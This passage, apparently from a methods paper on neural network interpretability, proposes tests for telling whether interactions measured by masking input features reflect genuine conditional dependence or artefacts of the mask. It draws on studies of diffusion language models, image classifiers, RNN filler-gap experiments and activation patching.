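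For text, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*, added masks that hide nothing to the inputs of diffusion language models, which write text by filling in mask tokens. Each prompt mixed 10 examples of a simple rule, such as "choose the adjective", with 40 distracting examples, and ended with a question that had a one-token answer. They put the extra masks after the answer slot, had the model fill every slot in one step, and scored only the answer.

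Appending extra masks lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in the base version of LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, and by up to 27 in the instruction-tuned version. Appending dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, so repeated tokens alone do not explain the drop. Much of the effect disappeared after LLaDA was fine-tuned to give the same answer regardless of the number of masks.

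This is strong evidence that a mask token can disturb a language model without hiding anything, even in a model trained on masks. It does not yet give I_sham, because Piskorz and colleagues measured accuracy, and there would be no interaction if each mask lowered the log-odds by the same amount. Scoring the answer in log-odds with zero, one and two extra masks would settle whether the masks interact. In these models a mask also signals that more text belongs there, so adding one is not purely neutral.

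They also used gradients to measure how sensitive the answer was to extra masks and ordinary tokens. In the base version of LLaDA, this sensitivity averaged 0.234 for an extra mask and 0.005 for an ordinary token, on a normalised scale. The base version of Dream, another diffusion model, had an even higher value for masks, 0.282, but lost only about 6 points of accuracy with some 20 extra masks. Gradients are therefore a poor substitute for adding the masks and measuring accuracy.

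Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, ran something close to the first half of the test, using exact edits instead of masks. The task was to tell cats from dogs in small photographs. Alavi added four artificial cues (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. The cues were computer-generated, so Alavi could flip any combination without hiding the animal, and tested all 16. Adding up the effects of single flips on each image predicted the accuracy after multiple flips almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

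So these networks combined the four cues almost additively. However, the cues were independent by design, and nobody would expect a border and a tint to depend on each other as a bird's head and body might. The R² also covers groups with very different accuracies, so it could be high even if there were small interactions. Alavi did not repeat the measurement with grey masks. No published study appears to have run both halves of the double test on the same features.

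### A full procedure

The double test takes little compute. For one pair in an otherwise intact input, computing I_grey takes four model calls, and each further replacement or added-grey test takes three more. The table lists the double test with seven other checks and gives the prediction of each reading in its pure form.

| Test | Quantity to compute | Conditional dependence predicts | Removal artefact predicts |
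|---|---|---|---|
| Natural replacement | I_nat | Same sign as I_grey, similar size | Near 0 |
| Added grey | I_sham | Near 0 | Close to I_grey |
| Several replacements | Sign and range of the interaction | Same sign, similar sizes | Sign or size depends on the replacement |
| Count-only control | I_grey minus the average for irrelevant pairs | Large | Near 0 |
| Random-output control | Strength by order, compared with random scores | Differs from random | Differs from random |
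| Context swap | Change in I_grey when the context changes the pair's role | Large | Near 0 |
| Natural minimal pairs | Mixed difference of four ordinary inputs | Not 0 | Near 0 |
| Two output scales | Mixed difference in log-odds and in probability | Not 0 in log-odds | Not 0 in log-odds |
| Activation patching | Mixed difference with internal states from a natural input | Same sign as I_grey | Near 0 |

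The random-output control and the two output scales rule out a third explanation, that the interaction comes from the arithmetic, but they do not separate the two readings.

### Several replacements and two controls

Researchers should compute the same interaction with several replacements, such as grey, the average colour, blur and patches from ten other photographs, and report every value. The main confound is a replacement that keeps some of the original information. Blur can make a real interaction look smaller because the network still recognises the blurred patch, and conditional sampling can change the interaction's sign through correlations alone.

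Among published work, Ren and colleagues' study of learned replacement values comes closest to this test. But their ratio R sums the absolute sizes of all interactions, so two replacements could have the same R even if every interaction changed sign between them. We therefore cannot tell from R whether a particular interaction persists when the replacement changes. Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket experiments are more useful because they followed known pairs across replacements.

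When the replacements are random samples, all four copies should use the same samples. For pairs of attention heads in GPT-2, Aghilar and colleagues found that using the same contexts and samples for all four scores reduced the variance of the mixed difference by a median factor of 886, with the same number of model calls. For a three-way XOR, this slightly increased the variance, so it does not always help.

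The count-only control compares the pair's interaction with those of irrelevant pairs, using the same number of masks for each. If the network reacts only to the number of masks, all the pairs will have the same interaction. Mask position is a confound because two adjacent squares may affect a network differently from two distant ones, so the irrelevant pairs should be as far apart and as visible as the pair being tested. One could instead correct the output first, but Sridhar and colleagues caution that linear corrections may work less well for some types of model.

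A researcher can run the random-output control by replacing the scores of all copies with independent random numbers and repeating the analysis, including any sampling of contexts. This shows how much of a U-shaped curve comes from averaging. The confound is that real scores, unlike the random ones, are similar for similar copies, so almost any network will differ from this control somewhere.

A better version shuffles the real scores only among copies with the same number of masks. This preserves the average score for each number of masks but removes any link to particular features. If the pair's real interaction lies well outside the range produced by many shuffles, it depends on which features are masked. Ren and colleagues did something related when they subtracted the interactions found in a white-noise image, but the network still processes an image in that case. None of the studies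 of context order described so far reports the shuffled control.

### Swapping the context

Deng and colleagues' definition varies how much of the context is visible but always takes it from the same input. The context swap takes the context from a different input and keeps the pair and the number of masks fixed. If the rest of the sentence determines how two words combine, a context with a different meaning should change their interaction.

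It takes two swaps to test this. One changes the pair's role, and the other changes about as many words but leaves the role alone. Here are invented scores for "never" and "fails", starting with the original sentence:

| Context | Both words | Only "never" | Only "fails" | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting … to impress | +3 | −1 | −2 | +1 | 7 |
| His singing … to delight | +2 | −2 | −2 | +1 | 7 |
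| Her acting … to disappoint | −3 | −3 | −2 | −5 | −3 |

The second context has different words but the same meaning for the pair, and the interaction stays at 7. In the third, "never fails" changes from praise to criticism, and the interaction falls by 10, to −3. It would have stayed at 7 if it came only from a reaction to the masks, and would have been −7 if it came only from the words and "disappoint" exactly reversed their effect.

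The value of −3 lies in between. Let c be the part that comes from the words and a the part that comes from the masks. If c reverses and a stays the same, then

c + a = 7 and −c + a = −3,

which gives c = 5 and a = 2. This is the same split as in the first example.

This split, however, assumes that the swap exactly reverses the words' contribution. If the words contributed 4 with "impress" and −6 with "disappoint", the same scores would give a mask part of 3. The swap shows only that the two contributions differ by 10. Appending one and two masks to the intact sentence gives an independent estimate of a, and a value of I_sham near 2 would support the first split.

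For photographs, this test could check the claim by Deng and colleagues that a bird's body and background resolve an ambiguous head. A researcher would keep two patches of the head, replace the rest of the bird with that of another species, and compare the result with that of using another bird of the same species.

The main confound is that the model's reaction to a mask may depend on the context. A grey square stands out more on smooth water than on a stone wall, so the two swaps should match in colour and texture. A constant interaction is also ambiguous. "New" and "York" probably interact in most sentences because they form a name. That would be a real effect of the pair, but it would not be evidence that the rest of the input matters.

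Li and Zhang come closest to this test among the studies that use masks. They plotted how the effect of one interaction varied over many examples of a category, such as motorbikes. But both the features and their surroundings changed between examples, so either could have caused the variation. No study appears to have kept a pair of features fixed, changed its context and measured the interaction with masks. Linguists have run a version of the test that uses ordinary sentences instead of masks.

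### Natural minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one respect. With two such differences there are four inputs, and all four can be natural. "Never" can alternate with "always", and "fails" with "manages":

- Her acting never fails to impress: +3
- Her acting never manages to impress: −3
- Her acting always fails to impress: −3
- Her acting always manages to impress: +3

With these invented scores, the mixed difference is 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. None of the sentences contains a mask, so the interaction cannot be a reaction to one. But its size can't be compared with the earlier 7. "Always" and "manages" have meanings of their own, so the 12 measures a contrast between words rather than the presence of a word against its absence, which the 7 was meant to measure. Only the signs can be compared, and only if the alternative word plays a fairly neutral role.

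*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) uses this design on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. A filler is a question word such as "what", and a gap is the empty position it belongs to. The paper's four conditions look like this:

- a: I know that Ann bought the car yesterday (no filler, no gap)
- b: I know what Ann bought the car yesterday (filler only)
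- c: I know that Ann bought yesterday (gap only)
- d: I know what Ann bought yesterday (both)

The score is surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gives to a word, here "yesterday". The paper's "wh-licensing interaction" is

[S(b) − S(a)] − [S(d) − S(c)],

where S is surprisal. Since surprisal is negative log-probability, this is exactly the mixed difference of the filler and the gap on a log-probability scale.

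*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives a typical value of about 4 bits for simple sentences. This means that the factor by which the filler multiplies the probability of "yesterday" is roughly 2⁴ = 16 times as large with a gap as without one.

The same paper tests gaps inside "islands", which are parts of a sentence that cannot contain a gap linked to a question word outside them, as in the ungrammatical "I know what Ann met the man who bought yesterday". If a network has learned this restriction, the interaction should drop towards zero, although the filler and the gap are still there. This context swap tests a clear prediction from grammar without using masks. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes positive results for recurrent networks on fillers and gaps, and later work that extended them to transformers and several kinds of island.

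These experiments are the best published evidence that the interaction of two features can depend on the surrounding sentence even when nothing is masked, but they have confounds. Sentences b and c are ungrammatical, so this design also includes unusual inputs. Island sentences tend to be more complicated, and complexity alone might weaken an interaction, so the comparison needs equally complicated sentences without an island.

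*Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) also objects that a single number may not show where the effect comes from. Surprisals of 6, 8, 9 and 7 bits for sentences a to d give differences of 2 (b − a) and 2 (c − d), which sum to 4. Surprisals of 6, 6, 11 and 7 bits give differences of 0 and 4, which have the same sum, but here the filler matters only when there is a gap. The paper therefore reports the two differences separately, and tests with masks should do the same.

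### Two output scales

Every mixed difference in this procedure should appear in both log-odds and probability, since features that are additive in log-odds can interact strongly in probability. The log-odds values are more informative, but nonlinearities elsewhere in the network can still affect them, and these are the main confound.

Scoring each prediction as right or wrong uses an even more extreme scale than probability. Alavi also tested bird photographs with two misleading cues, the land or water background and a watermark. A network with ordinary training classified 97.3% of the images correctly when only the watermark contradicted the label, 91.9% when only the background did, and 66.5% when both did. Even measured from a perfect score, the two separate drops total only 10.8 points, compared with 33.5 for the joint drop.

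The network could still be adding the cues' effects. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points on the logit scale and each contradictory cue reduces that lead by 2. The lead is then 3 with no contradictory cue, 1 with either cue alone and −1 with both. The mixed difference of the lead is 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, even though the network misclassifies only the image with both cues.

A test can also make the opposite mistake and miss cues that are present. The cat and dog images had eight redundant cues, so changing one rarely changed the prediction. A test based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while one based on the size of the predicted class's lead found all eight.

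### Patching internal activations

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, apply it to visual cues. They run an image classifier on a photograph and on a matched version without the cue. At a chosen layer, they replace the states at the cue's location with those from the second run and let the network finish. Their score for layer l is

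W_l = (z − z_l) / (z − z₀),

where z is the logit of the original prediction on the intact photograph, z_l the same logit after patching, and z₀ that logit on the version without the cue. A score of 1 means that the patch undoes the whole effect of the cue, and 0 means that it does nothing.

To measure an interaction, a researcher would patch the locations of features i and j separately and together, and compute

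I_l = z − z_i − z_j + z_ij.

The new states should come from one run in which natural content replaces both features. At the input, the calculation then gives I_nat. At later layers, it shows whether the rest of the network still combines the two locations. The calculation should then be repeated with states from a grey-masked run. An interaction that appears only with the grey states would support the removal-artefact reading.

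Wang and Lu's results point to the main confound. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on bird and car photographs. In 86% to 93% of cases, patching the cue's original location stopped working at some depth and did not recover. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the network and dataset. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations.

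Beyond that point, z_i, z_j and z_ij are all close to z, so I_l is close to zero whatever the network did with the features earlier. A zero is therefore evidence only at layers where the single patches still change the output. Because this depth varied between images, researchers should report W_l for each feature alongside I_l. Wang and Lu measured the effects of cues, not interactions between them.

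Patching could also test whether I_grey comes from the network's reaction to the mask. The added-grey test can identify internal units that respond to grey when it hides nothing. A researcher would then mask the pair as usual but hold these units at their values on the intact input. If I_grey disappears, it depended on those units. This would suggest that I_grey is an artefact of the mask, unless the same units also carry information about the picture.

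Other units may also compensate. For example, MacLeod and colleagues describe "backup" attention heads in a language model, which seem to copy a name only when the heads that normally do so are not working. They suggest a test that takes little compute, which is to disable a group of heads together and compare the resulting change with the sum of the changes from disabling each head alone. If the two differ, some of the heads interact. The heads may still interact if the two are equal, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

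Aghilar and colleagues measured such interactions among ten GPT-2 heads. Heads that continue repeated patterns worked together with heads that suppress the wrong name, with an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of only 0.003. A pattern-continuing head and a head that detects repeated words were purely redundant, with a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 0.226. But the study replaced each disabled head's output with an average, and a state containing several averages may be as different from the later layers' usual inputs as a patchwork of grey squares is from an image classifier's. Measuring interactions inside the network therefore does not by itself avoid removal artefacts.

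### When both readings are partly right

Real networks will probably give mixed results. In the simplest case, I_nat has the same sign as I_grey but is smaller, and I_sham makes up the rest. The context swap gives a similar split when it changes only part of an interaction.

If I_nat and I_sham are each about as large as I_grey, as in network C, a percentage split makes no sense. The network depends on the content and also reacts to the grey, and either alone would produce the interaction.

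A mask reaction can also depend on the input. Piskorz and colleagues found that extra masks generally did more damage to LLaDA when the prompt contained more distracting examples. An interaction caused by such a reaction could change under a context swap and look like conditional dependence. Researchers should measure I_sham in each context. If it changes as much as I_grey does, the swap has only shown that the context affects the mask reaction.

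Four natural inputs may show a clear interaction whose sign is opposite to that of I_grey. In that case, the network does combine the features, but I_grey has the wrong sign. This supports the conditional-dependence reading of the network and the removal-artefact reading of I_grey.

Finally, I_grey may be large while I_nat and I_sham are both near zero. A grey square that looks like an eye only when surrounded by fur would produce this pattern. The interaction depends on the particular image but still comes from the mask, so a test with added grey alone would miss the artefact.
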